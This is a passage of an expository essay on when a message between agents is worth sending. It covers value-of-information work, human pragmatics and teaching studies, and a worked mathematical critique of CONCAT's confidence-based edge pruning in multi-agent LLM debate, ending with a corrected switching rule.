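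The second error is to speak as soon as the value is positive, even if a later message would do more good. In another example from Becker and colleagues, two agents collect items at two successive points. Myopic agents speak at both points if they have something useful to report, while agents that compare speaking now with speaking one step later wait for the second point. Waiting halves the expected number of exchanges from 1 to 0.5 without reducing the reward. The observer at the window faced the same choice when calling out cost 1.

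The corrected method beat the myopic one in simulations of planetary rovers and mapping satellites, except when communication carried no penalty or was never useful. But the agents need a complete model of the problem in advance, and they still choose their other actions on the assumption that they will not communicate again. In *Myopic and Non-myopic Communication under Partial Observability*, Carlin and Zilberstein (2009) extended the approach to agents that are unsure even of their own situation. They similarly criticized existing methods for tending to underestimate the penalty for communicating, which leads agents to send too many messages.

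### How people choose what to tell

Cognitive scientists arrived at the speaker's problem through the study of language. A well-known model of how people use words, Rational Speech Acts (RSA), assumes that a speaker picks the phrase most likely to make the listener think of the right thing. This measures how well the listener understands, which need not be how much the listener benefits. Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, instead take the utility of a signal from the actions that follow it:

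expected utility of a signal = sum over actions of P(action | signal) × U(action, true goal).

To predict the receiver's action, the speaker works out which goals the receiver will consider likely after the signal, and what the receiver would do for each of them. The model is called the Imagined We because each partner imagines how someone looking at the task from above would direct them both. It draws on earlier work by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum for the theory of mind, and by Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee for deriving a signal's value from its consequences.

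In one simulation, two agents move around a grid that contains up to nine items. Only the signaler knows which item is the target. Reaching the target adds 8 points, and each step by either agent subtracts 1. The signaler can walk, give up, or, without losing points, send a signal that names either the target's color or its shape. With six or more items on the grid, every signal fits at least two items.

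Suppose the signaler says "red" and there are two red items, each three steps from the receiver. If the receiver picks one at random, the signal is worth 0.5 × (8 − 3) + 0.5 × (−3) = 1. But if one of the items is right beside the signaler, the receiver can reason that the signaler would have fetched that one itself, so the target must be the other. The same word is now worth 5, only because the receiver interprets it differently.

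Stacy and colleagues compared the Imagined We with two simpler models on trials where asking for help was the best choice. With nine items, the Imagined We achieved 71.5% of the highest possible utility. A version of RSA that could also act achieved 3.7%, mainly because its signaler expected the receiver to misunderstand and so did not ask. A model that divided up the work sensibly but ignored the finer points of word choice achieved 19.4%. It always asked, but its receiver often went to the wrong item. In all these tests the receiver reasoned exactly as the signaler's model predicted, which a speaker can't count on with a real listener.

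*Overloaded Communication as Paternalistic Helping* similarly combines RSA with a model of theory of mind, for partners who share a task but see it differently. Psychologists call help "paternalistic" when it follows the helper's view of what is good for someone against that person's wishes. The observer who calls out to the student is not paternalistic about lunch, because she uses her own knowledge of where the trucks are to help him get the food he prefers.

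Young children sometimes override a request for the other person's good. *What You Want Versus What's Good for You* reports experiments with 100 five-year-olds, in which children asked for chocolate gave fruit snacks instead if the chocolate would make the other person sick. When the alternative was carrots, they did not override the request, even though the chocolate would still make the person sick. In the formula, their U combined what the recipient wanted with what was good for them.

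Children also seem to consider what a learner would manage without them. Sophie Bridgers, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Hyowon Gweon let children aged 5 to 7 explore two toys and then asked which one they wanted to teach someone else to use. The toys differed in how fun they were (an orb that lit up in different colors appealed more than one that played music) and in how hard they were to work out (some had more buttons or needed a particular combination). According to Stanford News' *Young children have intuitions of great teachers, Stanford researchers find* (2019), the children's choices across six conditions matched a model that maximizes the learner's benefit. They favored toys that were more fun and toys that were harder to figure out alone.

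The children preferred to teach the harder toy. A learner will soon work out an easy toy without help, so teaching it changes little, however much fun it is. The children were therefore comparing a₁ with a₀, or doing something that gives the same answers. This fits the broader theory in *The naïve utility calculus*, where Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose that people, from a young age, assume that others choose their actions by weighing expected rewards against expected costs. Two of the older children instead left the harder toy for the learner, explaining that they wanted to give the learner a chance to solve a challenging problem. If discovery is itself a pleasure, telling deprives the learner of it, and the speaker has to count that loss in U.

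Researchers who study language have long asked what a speaker should do when the truest thing to say is not the most useful. Theodore Sumers and colleagues tested this in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (2023), using a signaling game in which truthfulness and usefulness could conflict. When they did, participants traded one off against the other by degrees, caring both about what the listener would do and about whether the listener would end up with true beliefs.

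### How a true message can do harm

Good's theorem guarantees that free information never lowers a lone decision-maker's expected utility. A speaker has no such guarantee, even if it tells the truth and wants only what is best for the receiver.

Suppose this time that the student wants Mexican food but gives only a 0.5 chance that the truck is behind the building. Looking is then worth 5 to him, so he will settle for Korean food, worth 6. The observer can see that the Mexican truck is there but has sold out. If she truthfully calls out "The Mexican truck is here!", he sets off, finds nothing to eat, comes back and ends up with a utility of 2. Given what she knows, the message is worth −4 (not counting any utility lost by speaking), even though it raises his own expected utility from 6 to 8 when he hears it.

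Good's proof uses a single set of beliefs both to choose the action and to calculate its expected utility. In the speaker's formula, the receiver chooses using its own beliefs, but the speaker evaluates that choice using different ones. The receiver's new choice can therefore be worse than the old one by the speaker's estimate. In this example, the observer can prevent that by adding that the truck has sold out, because the student then stays put and telling the student does no harm.

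Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee remark that a message has the same value for sender and receiver when the two have exactly the same preferences. The food-truck cases show that their beliefs have to match too. The observer and the student both wanted the student to have a good lunch, but the news that the truck was absent was worth 4 by the observer's beliefs and 0.8 by the student's.

A true message can also disrupt an arrangement that was working well. In the first air-defense scenario, one missile had a warhead five times as large as the other's. The speaker's best plan was to shoot at the large missile and hope that the other battery would take the small one, B. Announcing "I'll shoot down B" had a value of −1.26, because it would have drawn the other battery to the large missile instead of the small one.

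An unreliable channel can also make sending an acknowledgment worse than staying silent. In one version of the two-robot example, the other robot can see the high point and has said so, but doubts that its message arrived. It therefore expects the speaker to go to the high point, and is indifferent between going to the low point and staying put. The speaker can expect a payoff of 3 from going to the high point. An acknowledgment certain to arrive would be worth 2, because the other robot would take the high point and leave the low one to the speaker. If the acknowledgment has a 0.4 probability of arriving, the speaker no longer knows which plan the other robot is following. Its best action then has an expected payoff of 2.6, so the acknowledgment is worth −0.4. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee find that the acknowledgment's value is negative whenever its chance of arrival is below one half.

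Misplaced trust does similar damage when agents exchange answers. In the earlier two-option question, suppose errors are independent and the receiver is right with probability 0.7. The source knows it is right on only 60% of such questions, but the receiver believes the figure is 80%. The receiver will adopt the source's answer whenever they disagree, so an honest report lowers the receiver's accuracy from 70% to 60%. By the source's estimate, the report is worth −0.1. If the source also states its true reliability and the receiver believes it, the receiver keeps its own answer and avoids the loss.

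## How is the formula for language-model agents derived?

CONCAT reduces communication in the form of multi-agent debate where every agent reads all the others' answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested that form with three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. Accuracy on arithmetic problems was 82%, compared with 67% for a single copy and 69% for a majority vote without discussion. On grade-school math problems, debate reached 85% and the vote 81%.

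Training such a team is one way to find out which links it could do without. *AgentDropout* (2025) describes a method that gives each link a weight, samples many communication patterns, adjusts the weights according to how well those patterns perform, and removes the links whose weights stay small. Ma and colleagues object that this training takes extra computation and ties a team to the kind of task it was trained on. CONCAT (short for "consensus- and confidence-driven ad hoc teaming") needs no training and scores each link, or edge, from the agents' answers and their confidence in them.

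### From five answers to a few edges

The procedure has six steps:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing the others' work, and the system records its confidence.
2. The system groups agents whose answers are the same or similar.
3. The most confident agent in each group becomes its leader.
4. For every ordered pair of leaders, the system calculates a benefit score, which predicts how much one leader would gain from reading the other's answer.
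5. The system removes the edges with low scores.
6. Each leader reads the answers that reach it along the remaining edges and revises its own. All the other agents keep the answers they had.

Steps 2 to 6 can repeat. At the end, the system either takes a majority vote or has a language model read all the agents' outputs and write the final answer.

An agent's confidence is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its response. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.90, the confidence is 0.85. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Probability is Not Enough* that this measure can be overconfident.

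Suppose three of five agents answer B to a multiple-choice question, with confidences of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and the other two answer C, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.70. The B agent at 0.60 and the C agent at 0.90 become leaders. Full debate among the five agents would have 20 edges, while communication between the two leaders has two, one in each direction. If all five had given the same answer, there would be one leader and no edges.

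Step 5 keeps an edge only if its score is not negative and reaches a chosen percentile of all the scores in that round. The paper's settings leave the percentile unclear. They give an "edge retention rate" of 0.7, which suggests keeping 70% of the edges, but the algorithm uses the corresponding number as the percentile below which it removes edges, so 0.7 would remove about 70% of them. With three leaders and six edges, the first reading would keep four edges and the second would keep two. With two leaders whose edges have different scores, only the better edge can survive on either reading (assuming the usual interpolation between values).

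### What the derivation assumes

The benefit score for a source that disagrees comes from a formula for the receiver's expected gain. Ma and colleagues make four assumptions to derive it:

- An agent's confidence is the probability that its answer is right. The B leader's average token probability of 0.6 therefore becomes c = 0.6.
- The receiver chooses between two answers, its own and the source's. On a four-option question, it ignores the other two options.
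- Given the right answer, the agents' beliefs are independent, like the errors in the earlier worked case.
- The receiver takes the source's confidence at face value. If the C leader's confidence is 0.9, the B leader uses 0.9 as its estimate that the C leader is right.

The source's number, q, also depends on how different the two answers are. When the source disagrees, q is its confidence multiplied by one minus the similarity of the answers. Ma and colleagues call this product the "effective signal strength". On multiple-choice questions, two different letters have a similarity of 0, so q is the source's confidence. Two different computer programs can be partly similar. If their similarity is 0.3 and the source's confidence is 0.9, q is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

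### The exact formula

Before communication, the receiver's expected utility is c. It then learns that the source has given a different answer. Since the derivation allows only two answers, one of two hypotheses must be true:

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of the source's signal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver's answer is right | c | 1 − q | c(1 − q) |
| The source's answer is right | 1 − c | q | (1 − c)q |

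These products are the probabilities of the two kinds of disagreement in the earlier worked case, where they came to 0.14 and 0.24. Call their sum Z. Dividing each product by Z gives the posterior probability of each hypothesis, and the receiver chooses the answer with the larger one. Ma and colleagues then subtract the expected utility from before communication:

CONCAT's EUC = max[ c(1 − q), (1 − c)q ] / Z − c.

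For the B leader reading the C leader's answer, c = 0.6 and q = 0.9. The products 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 add up to 0.42. The source's answer has a posterior probability of 0.36/0.42 = 0.857, so the B leader should switch, and CONCAT's EUC is 0.857 − 0.6 = 0.257. The gain on dissent has the same first term but subtracts the updated probability of the old answer instead of the original c.

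Ma and colleagues state three propositions about this formula, although none of them holds for every combination of c and q. According to the first, the EUC is positive exactly when q is greater than

c² / (1 − 2c + 2c²).

This threshold follows from requiring the posterior probability of the source's answer to exceed c. Writing that condition as (1 − c)q / Z > c and collecting the terms in q gives the expression above.

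The threshold is easier to understand in terms of odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The source's odds have to exceed the square of the receiver's. At c = 0.6 the receiver's odds are 1.5, so the source's must be above 2.25, which means that q must be above 0.692. The C leader's odds are 9, well over the threshold. Because of the squaring, the threshold climbs steeply as the receiver becomes more confident:

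| Receiver's confidence, c | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for q | 0.308 | 0.500 | 0.692 | 0.845 | 0.941 | 0.988 |

Ma and colleagues interpret this to mean that a highly confident receiver benefits only from a correspondingly stronger challenge, while an unsure one can benefit from a moderately confident dissenter. The reverse edge, from the B leader to the C leader, illustrates the first case. The receiver now has c = 0.9 and the source has q = 0.6, far below the threshold of 0.988. The C leader's answer is still more probable, but its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.857, so the formula gives an EUC of −0.043.

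The second proposition is that the EUC rises with q and falls with c, and the third is that the EUC is zero only at the threshold. Ma and colleagues use the propositions to justify removing every edge with a negative score. They argue that the source's signal on such an edge is too weak to overcome what the receiver already believes, so communication would be harmful or neutral on average.

### The working formula

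CONCAT does not use the exact formula when it runs. Ma and colleagues give two reasons: that the formula is numerically unstable when c is close to 1, because Z approaches 0, and that it leaves out the tendency of language models to stick to their first answer. They replace it with a score that has three terms:

score = 4c(1 − c)q − 0.2 × (1 + 2c)/(2 + 2c + 2q) + 0.2 × (1 − c).

They call the first term the "correction gain", the second the "inertia discount" and the third "epistemic openness".

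The correction gain comes from a Taylor expansion, which here means replacing a curve by the straight line that touches it at one point. The point is q = 0.5, where the source is as likely to be wrong as right, and the curve is the part of the exact formula in which the source's answer wins. At that point the source's answer has a posterior probability of 1 − c, so the formula gives 1 − 2c. The slope of the curve is c(1 − c)/Z², and since Z is one half there, the slope is 4c(1 − c). The straight line is therefore

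EUC ≈ (1 − 2c) + 4c(1 − c)(q − 0.5).

For c = 0.6 and q = 0.9, this gives −0.2 + 0.96 × 0.4 = 0.184, compared with an exact value of 0.257. The working formula then keeps only the term containing q, 4c(1 − c)q, which is 0.864 here, and drops the remaining −0.68. The result can rank edges, but it is no longer a change in probability, since a receiver that is right with probability 0.6 can gain at most 0.4.

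The multiplier 4c(1 − c) is 1 for a receiver with c = 0.5, 0.64 at 0.8 and 0.36 at 0.9, and it approaches 0 as c approaches either 0 or 1. Ma and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how receptive the agent is to correction, which is highest at moderate confidence and very low at extreme confidence.

#### Sticking to the first answer

Ma and colleagues intend the inertia discount to account for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to one's first judgment, and cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on it. The discount depends on an estimate of how likely the receiver is to keep its answer. They borrow the estimate's form from the Beta-Binomial model, a standard way to estimate a probability from a record of successes and failures.

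The model begins with a Beta distribution, whose parameters a and b act like counts of earlier successes and failures. It then adds the observed successes and failures to these counts. After y successes in n trials, the estimated probability of success is (a + y)/(a + b + n) (Breheny, *Bayesian Modeling in Biostatistics*). Setting a and b to 1 makes every probability equally plausible at the start. Three heads in four tosses of an unfamiliar coin would then give an estimate of 4/6, or about 0.67, for the probability of heads.

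CONCAT has no record of how often an agent has kept its answer, so it uses the two confidences in place of counts. The receiver's confidence adds 2c imaginary cases of staying, and the source's adds 2q imaginary cases of switching. The estimate is therefore (1 + 2c)/(2 + 2c + 2q). For the B leader this is 2.2/5 = 0.44, and multiplying by 0.2 gives a discount of 0.088. The estimate always lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so the discount lies between 0.05 and 0.15.

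Experiments provide some support for an estimate that rises with c. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models from four families answer questions after up to nine invented participants had all given the same wrong answer. The factual questions were all ones that the model answered correctly on its own. For example, a model asked alone for the oldest college in Cambridge correctly named Peterhouse, but it changed to King's College after the others had given that answer. The models were initially more confident about questions on which they never adopted the group's answer than about those on which they did so at least once.

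The evidence that models defer more to a confident source is less consistent. Models conformed more when the invented participants sounded sure of themselves. When the participants sounded unsure, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 conformed less, but Mistral and Qwen2 conformed more. The wording of the instructions also matters. Du and colleagues made debates longer by prompting the models to trust their own answers more. CONCAT's estimate, however, depends only on the two confidences.

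#### Openness and the total score

The epistemic openness term adds 0.2 × (1 − c), so it is largest for the least confident receivers. Ma and colleagues cite Howard's work on the value of information for the idea that an uncertain agent has more to gain from another signal. The term gives an uncertain receiver some benefit even when the source is weak. For the B leader, the term is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

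The last two terms both have a weight of 0.2. Ma and colleagues chose this value after trying five values between 0.10 and 0.30, and it does not follow from the theory.

These are the results for both edges in the example:

| | B leader reads C leader | C leader reads B leader |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's confidence, c | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Source's confidence, q | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| CONCAT's exact EUC | 0.257 | −0.043 |
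| Correction gain | 0.864 | 0.216 |
| Inertia discount | −0.088 | −0.112 |
| Epistemic openness | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Working score | 0.856 | 0.124 |

The second edge has a negative exact EUC but a positive working score, so it passes the first test and fails the second, the percentile cut. The B leader therefore reads the C leader's answer, and the C leader reads nothing. If the B leader switches to C, the vote changes from 3–2 for B to 3–2 for C, because the non-leaders keep their answers.

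### When the source agrees

CONCAT has a separate rule for a source whose answer is similar enough to the receiver's to count as support. In that case q is the source's confidence multiplied by the similarity of the answers, and the score is

0.2 × (q − c).

If two leaders' programs have a similarity of 0.8 and their confidences are 0.9 and 0.6, the score for the less confident leader reading the other is 0.2 × (0.72 − 0.6) = 0.024. The score in the opposite direction is 0.2 × (0.48 − 0.9) = −0.084, so the system removes that edge. Ma and colleagues call the benefit "confidence reinforcement". The rule does not come from the exact formula, which covers only disagreement.

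This rule seldom applies. On multiple-choice and math questions, CONCAT groups agents by exact answer and picks one leader from each group to debate, so any two leaders disagree. Programs are the exception because they can be partly similar. CONCAT groups them by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar items, with a similarity threshold of 0.45, so leaders from different groups could still have written programs with a good deal in common.

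### Whose benefit, and who calculates it

The utility in CONCAT's derivation is the correctness of one receiver, not of the team's final answer, and the score does not depend on the number of agents behind each leader. Ma and colleagues also look only at the receiver when they check which exchanges helped. They count an exchange as helpful if the receiver was wrong before it and right afterwards.

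Neither the exact formula nor the working one subtracts a cost k for reading a message. CONCAT instead limits communication with the percentile cut, so whether it keeps an edge depends on how that edge's score compares with the others in the same round.

The system calculates the scores, and no agent decides whether to speak. Unlike the observer at the window, who considered what the student believed and how the student might react, the C leader does not consider the B leader's beliefs or possible reactions. Ma and colleagues call their method a "lightweight ToM-inspired heuristic" that works "without explicit mental state representation". In *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026), by contrast, the sender assigns probabilities to the types of receiver it might be addressing and uses them to choose its message.

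## Does the derivation hold?

Given its assumptions, CONCAT's exact formula updates the receiver's beliefs correctly, but it then subtracts the wrong baseline. It uses c, the probability that the receiver's answer was right before anyone knew of a disagreement, and that probability changes once the source disagrees.

When the C leader (c = 0.9) reads the B leader (q = 0.6), it keeps its own answer, and the long-run accuracy of that answer doesn't change. The formula still gives −0.043, because it counts evidence against the answer as harm.

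The mistake matters more when the source is more accurate than the receiver. At c = 0.7 and q = 0.8, a receiver that switches to the source's answer whenever they disagree raises its accuracy from 70% to 80%, but the formula gives 0.632 − 0.7 = −0.068. At c = 0.9 and q = 0.98, the formula gives −0.055, although switching after a disagreement would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.155 to 0.845.

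The right baseline is the old answer's updated probability, c(1 − q)/Z, which gives the gain on dissent:

max[ c(1 − q), (1 − c)q ] / Z − c(1 − q) / Z = max(0, q − c) / Z.

This is positive exactly when q > c. A receiver with c = 0.7 therefore benefits from any source with q above 0.7, whereas CONCAT's threshold is 0.845.

*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) defines the value of a piece of news in the same way. If utility is measured in money, this value is the most that someone could have paid for the news without regretting it. When the best action changes at a probability of 0.5, news that moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.9 is valuable because it changes the best action, while news that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing.

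Frankel and Kamenica also prove that a measure of news matches its value in some decision problem only if it meets certain conditions, including that news never has negative value and that news which leaves beliefs unchanged has zero value. CONCAT's formula breaks both of these. At c = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the source's dissent leaves the receiver's belief at 0.3, but the formula gives a benefit of 0.4. The receiver, choosing between only two answers, could have made that improvement without the message.

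*Changes in Utility as Information* discusses the subtraction that CONCAT uses, expected utility after an observation minus expected utility before it. It notes that the difference can be negative for a single observation, and argues that the decision-maker should neither regret such an observation nor discard it. Only the average over all possible observations equals the value of information. At c = 0.7 and q = 0.8, agreement has probability 0.62 and raises the receiver's expected utility by 0.203, while dissent has probability 0.38 and lowers it by 0.068. The average is 0.62 × 0.203 − 0.38 × 0.068 = 0.10, which is the correct value. Ma and colleagues use only the dissent figure. The agent built by Dong and colleagues takes the average by simulating the replies a user might give, weighting the utility after each reply by that reply's probability, and then subtracting the utility of acting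 immediately.

### Where the three propositions fail

The propositions about the exact formula are easy to test by holding c at 0.7 and varying q:

| Source's probability of being right, q | CONCAT's exact EUC | Gain on dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.203 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.200 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.068 | 0.263 |
| 0.9 | 0.094 | 0.588 |

The EUC is positive at q = 0.2, which contradicts the first proposition, that it is positive only when q exceeds 0.845. It falls until q reaches 0.7, which contradicts the second, that it always rises with q. It is also zero at q = 0.5, which contradicts the third, that it is zero only at the threshold. The claim that the EUC always falls as c rises is wrong too, because with q = 0.8 it rises from −0.3 at c = 0.8 to −0.208 at c = 0.9.

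All of these failures occur because the receiver keeps its own answer when q is below c. The formula then becomes c(1 − q)/Z − c, which falls as q rises. The propositions hold when q > c, where the receiver adopts the source's answer. For a receiver with c above one half, the exact EUC is negative when q lies between 0.5 and CONCAT's threshold, and positive on either side of that range. For a receiver with c below one half, it is never negative.

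The value at q = 0.2 is positive because the derivation counts support for the receiver's answer as a benefit. On a two-option question, disagreement from a source that is usually wrong does support that answer, but the receiver would have given it anyway.

CONCAT lowers q when the answers are partly similar, so even a confident source can have a q below one half. If two programs have a similarity of 0.4 and CONCAT treats them as dissenting, a source with confidence 0.8 gets q = 0.48. In Bayes' rule, this means that the source is wrong more often than right. But resemblance to the receiver's program does not make the source's program less likely to work. Two programs can share nearly every line and differ in the line that contains the bug.

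The rule for supporters, 0.2 × (q − c), has a similar fault. It gives a negative score to agreement from a less confident source, although such agreement still makes the shared answer more likely to be right. If c = 0.7 and q = 0.6 on a two-option question, agreement raises the probability that the answer is right from 0.7 to 0.778. The receiver's accuracy does not change, because its answer stays the same. A negative score is therefore wrong whether the benefit is measured by the change in probability or by the change in accuracy.

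### What the approximation does to the sign

The working score starts from a linear approximation to the exact formula around q = 0.5. For a receiver with c above 0.5, this approximation uses the wrong branch of the formula. At q = 0.5 such a receiver would keep its own answer, so the exact EUC is zero and its slope is −4c(1 − c). Ma and colleagues expand the expression for switching, whose slope has the opposite sign. At c = 0.7 and q = 0.5, their line gives −0.4 and is rising, while the exact formula gives 0 and is falling.

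The line is also inaccurate for strong sources, where switching is right. At q = 1 it equals 1 − 2c², which is negative for any c above about 0.707. If CONCAT used the whole line, it would predict that a receiver with c = 0.8 loses by hearing a source that is never wrong.

CONCAT avoids this by dropping the constant, 1 − 4c + 2c², which is −0.82 at c = 0.7. The remaining term, 4c(1 − c)q, is never negative, so the working score is positive almost everywhere, even for the C leader reading the B leader, where the true gain is zero. The score turns negative only when c exceeds about 0.943 if q is 0.5, or about 0.976 if q is 1.

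Whether a receiver passes the zero cutoff thus depends almost entirely on its confidence. A receiver with c = 0.9 passes with any source that is right at least half the time, while a receiver with c = 0.98 fails even with a source that is always right. Ma and colleagues justify the cutoff by the sign of the exact formula, but the two formulas are negative for different inputs. The exact formula also has the wrong sign whenever q lies between c and the threshold.

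Expanding the correct quantity at q = 0.5 would not have worked either. For a receiver with c above one half, max(0, q − c) is zero until q reaches c and then rises. Its tangent at q = 0.5 is therefore zero everywhere, so the expansion would value every source at nothing. This is a classic result in economics for choices among a few actions, where the first small amount of information can be worth nothing because it is too weak to change the choice. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information, and that it disappears if each amount comes in the form most useful to the decision-maker. That choice of form is not available when one raises the accuracy of a source that gives only an answer.

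Numerical instability doesn't make an approximation necessary either. As c approaches 1, Z approaches 1 − q, so it approaches 0 only if q also approaches 1. With c = 0.99 and q = 0.6, Z is 0.402. Bayes' rule is undefined if both agents are completely certain of different answers, but capping confidence just below 1 prevents that. The exact formula is still sensitive when c and q are both close to 1. With c = 0.99, raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the source's posterior probability from 0.5 to 0.91. The difference q − c involves no division and changes by only 0.009 over the same range.

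### Inertia and openness

Ma and colleagues are right that a real receiver may not switch when it should. But inertia reduces the effect of a message, so it should multiply the benefit instead of being subtracted from it. Let s be the probability that the receiver switches after dissent, and suppose that it switches equally often whether it was right or wrong. Its expected gain before anyone compares the answers is then

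s × (q − c).

At c = 0.7 and q = 0.8, a receiver that switches half the time gains 0.05 instead of 0.10. One that never switches gains nothing and loses only the effort of reading.

This expression can be negative because an agent may switch when it should have stayed, which is a better reason than CONCAT's. If the C leader defers to the B leader one time in five, its accuracy falls by 0.2 × 0.3, from 90% to 84%. More inertia would reduce this loss, but CONCAT's discount penalizes every edge for inertia.

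Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, describe such losses in general by writing the value of a message as a gain minus a "protocol tax". The gain is how much the message could help the best receiver of the same kind, and it is never negative because that receiver could ignore the message. The tax is how much the message widens the gap between the actual receiver and the best one. For the C leader that gives way one time in five, the gain is 0 and the tax is 0.06.

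In the experiments, messages sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had to choose the next target and type of action, with or without a short message from a larger Qwen model that had seen more of the task. On ContextBench, which involves finding relevant code, the message raised accuracy from 0.633 to 0.775. On ToolSandbox, a test of software tool use, the smaller model's accuracy was already 0.889 without a message, and the message lowered it to 0.653.

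CONCAT may make this kind of error more likely because the published algorithm passes on only the source's answer, while the derivation assumes that the receiver uses the source's confidence to decide whether to switch. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), each agent sends a confidence score from 0 to 10 along with its answer. The researchers train the agents to give accurate scores and also to use one another's, since agents may not respond sensibly to the scores they receive.

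The openness term, 0.2 × (1 − c), rewards the receiver's uncertainty whether or not the message can improve its choice. In Howard's theory, uncertainty alone adds no value. An unsure receiver has more to gain from a good source, but the difference q − c already includes that. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* states the general point for a sender that can ask about its receiver: a query may identify the receiver well and still have no value if the best message is the same whatever the reply.

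The common weight of 0.2 has only weak support. In tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a weight of 0.10 raised the average time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 51 seconds to 80. Ma and colleagues explain that a small discount leaves too many edges in place. But when they kept every edge between leaders by switching off edge removal, the time was only 52 seconds, so extra edges cannot account for the delay.

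### Can the score still rank edges?

CONCAT could still rank edges sensibly even if its units and zero point are wrong. For receivers with c above one half, the working score rises with q and falls with c, as q − c does. This is the best defence of the formula, and it is quite strong for small groups of leaders.

Suppose two leaders disagree on a multiple-choice question, with confidences a < b. The correction gain is 4ab(1 − a) when the less confident leader reads the other, and 4ab(1 − b) in the opposite direction. The first is larger, and the other two terms of the score favor the same direction. With two leaders, CONCAT therefore always ranks the edge from the more confident leader to the less confident one higher, and the correct rule would keep the same edge.

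The defence extends to three leaders whose confidences are different and all above one half. Three of their six edges run from a more confident leader to a less confident one, and the score always ranks these above the other three. Compared with each of the other three, each of these edges has a less confident receiver or a more confident source, or connects the same pair in the better direction. Keeping half the edges would then be right if reading carried no penalty. CONCAT's retention setting keeps four or two, depending on how one interprets it, so it either keeps one useless edge or drops one useful edge.

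With more leaders, the order can go wrong. These are the results for several pairs:

| Receiver, c | Source, q | CONCAT's exact EUC | Working score | Gain on dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.257 | 0.856 | 0.714 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.068 | 0.636 | 0.263 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.049 | 0.506 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.055 | 0.276 | 0.690 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.043 | 0.124 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.311 | −0.018 | 0.338 |

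The working score can rank a useless edge above a very useful one. If four leaders have confidences of 0.55, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.98, the score ranks the 0.60 leader reading the 0.55 leader above the 0.90 leader reading the 0.98 leader. This happens because the factor 4c(1 − c) shrinks the score of every edge into a confident receiver, however good the source.

When confidence is below one half, the score can rank receivers in the wrong order. With q = 0.8, a receiver with c = 0.2 scores 0.602 and one with c = 0.5 scores 0.813, although the first has twice as much to gain. Confidences this low make sense on questions with four options. A single Llama-3-8B-Instruct model answered only 48% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so its confidence would be below one half on some of them if it matched its accuracy. Ma and colleagues suggest improving their predictor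 through better calibration, a closer match between confidence and accuracy, but this would also push more receivers into the range where the score ranks them in the wrong order.

A ranking requires less of the confidences than the exact formula does, because it needs only the more confident agent to be, usually, the one more likely to be right. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from CONCAT's, provides some evidence that this condition holds. It reports that token probabilities are often close to 1, but that their averages over a whole response still differ slightly and consistently between right and wrong solutions to math problems. At values this close to 1, CONCAT's zero cutoff would remove edges regardless of their rank, so the defence works better for a version of CONCAT without the cutoff.

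### A corrected rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) solved a closely related problem in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a rule decides whether to pass the question to a more expensive one. They proved that the best rule is again q − c > k, which passes the question on exactly when the second model's chance of being right on it exceeds the first's by more than the cost.

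A cascade that uses only the first model's confidence can fail. If the second model is a specialist, for instance, the first may be unsure on exactly the questions where the second is even worse. The cascade could instead compare the two models' stated confidences, but it would then have to run the expensive model on every question, which cascades are meant to avoid. CONCAT can make this comparison without extra runs because all its agents have already answered.

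Because CONCAT has also compared the answers, the relevant benefit is the one after dissent. For a receiver that switches with probability s, the corrected rule is to keep an edge only if

s × (q − c) / Z > k.

If a question has m options and each wrong one is equally likely to be chosen, the full probability of dissent is Z = c(1 − q) + q(1 − c) + (1 − c)(1 − q)(m − 2)/(m − 1). With m = 2, c = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.263 for a receiver that always switches and 0.132 for one that switches half the time. If k is 0.15, the edge is worth keeping only for the receiver that always switches.

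The rule also exposes a gap in the case for debate. Under CONCAT's assumptions, the system already knows both answers and both confidences, so it could replace the receiver's answer with the more confident one and skip the reading. Reading is worth its cost only if the receiver can judge the source's reasoning and so switch more often when it should than when it shouldn't. Let u be the probability that it switches when it is wrong and the source is right, and t the probability that it switches when it is right and the source is wrong. Reading then beats simply taking the more confident answer if

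[ u(1 − c)q − tc(1 − q) − max(0, q − c) ] / Z > k.

Suppose that u = 0.9 and t = 0.2, with c = 0.7, q = 0.8 and two options as before. Reading raises the chance of a right answer by 0.495 and copying raises it by 0.263, so reading is better than copying if k is below 0.232. If u and t are equal, the receiver cannot tell good reasoning from bad, and copying is at least as good as reading whatever the value of k.

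## What changes with more agents or shared evidence?

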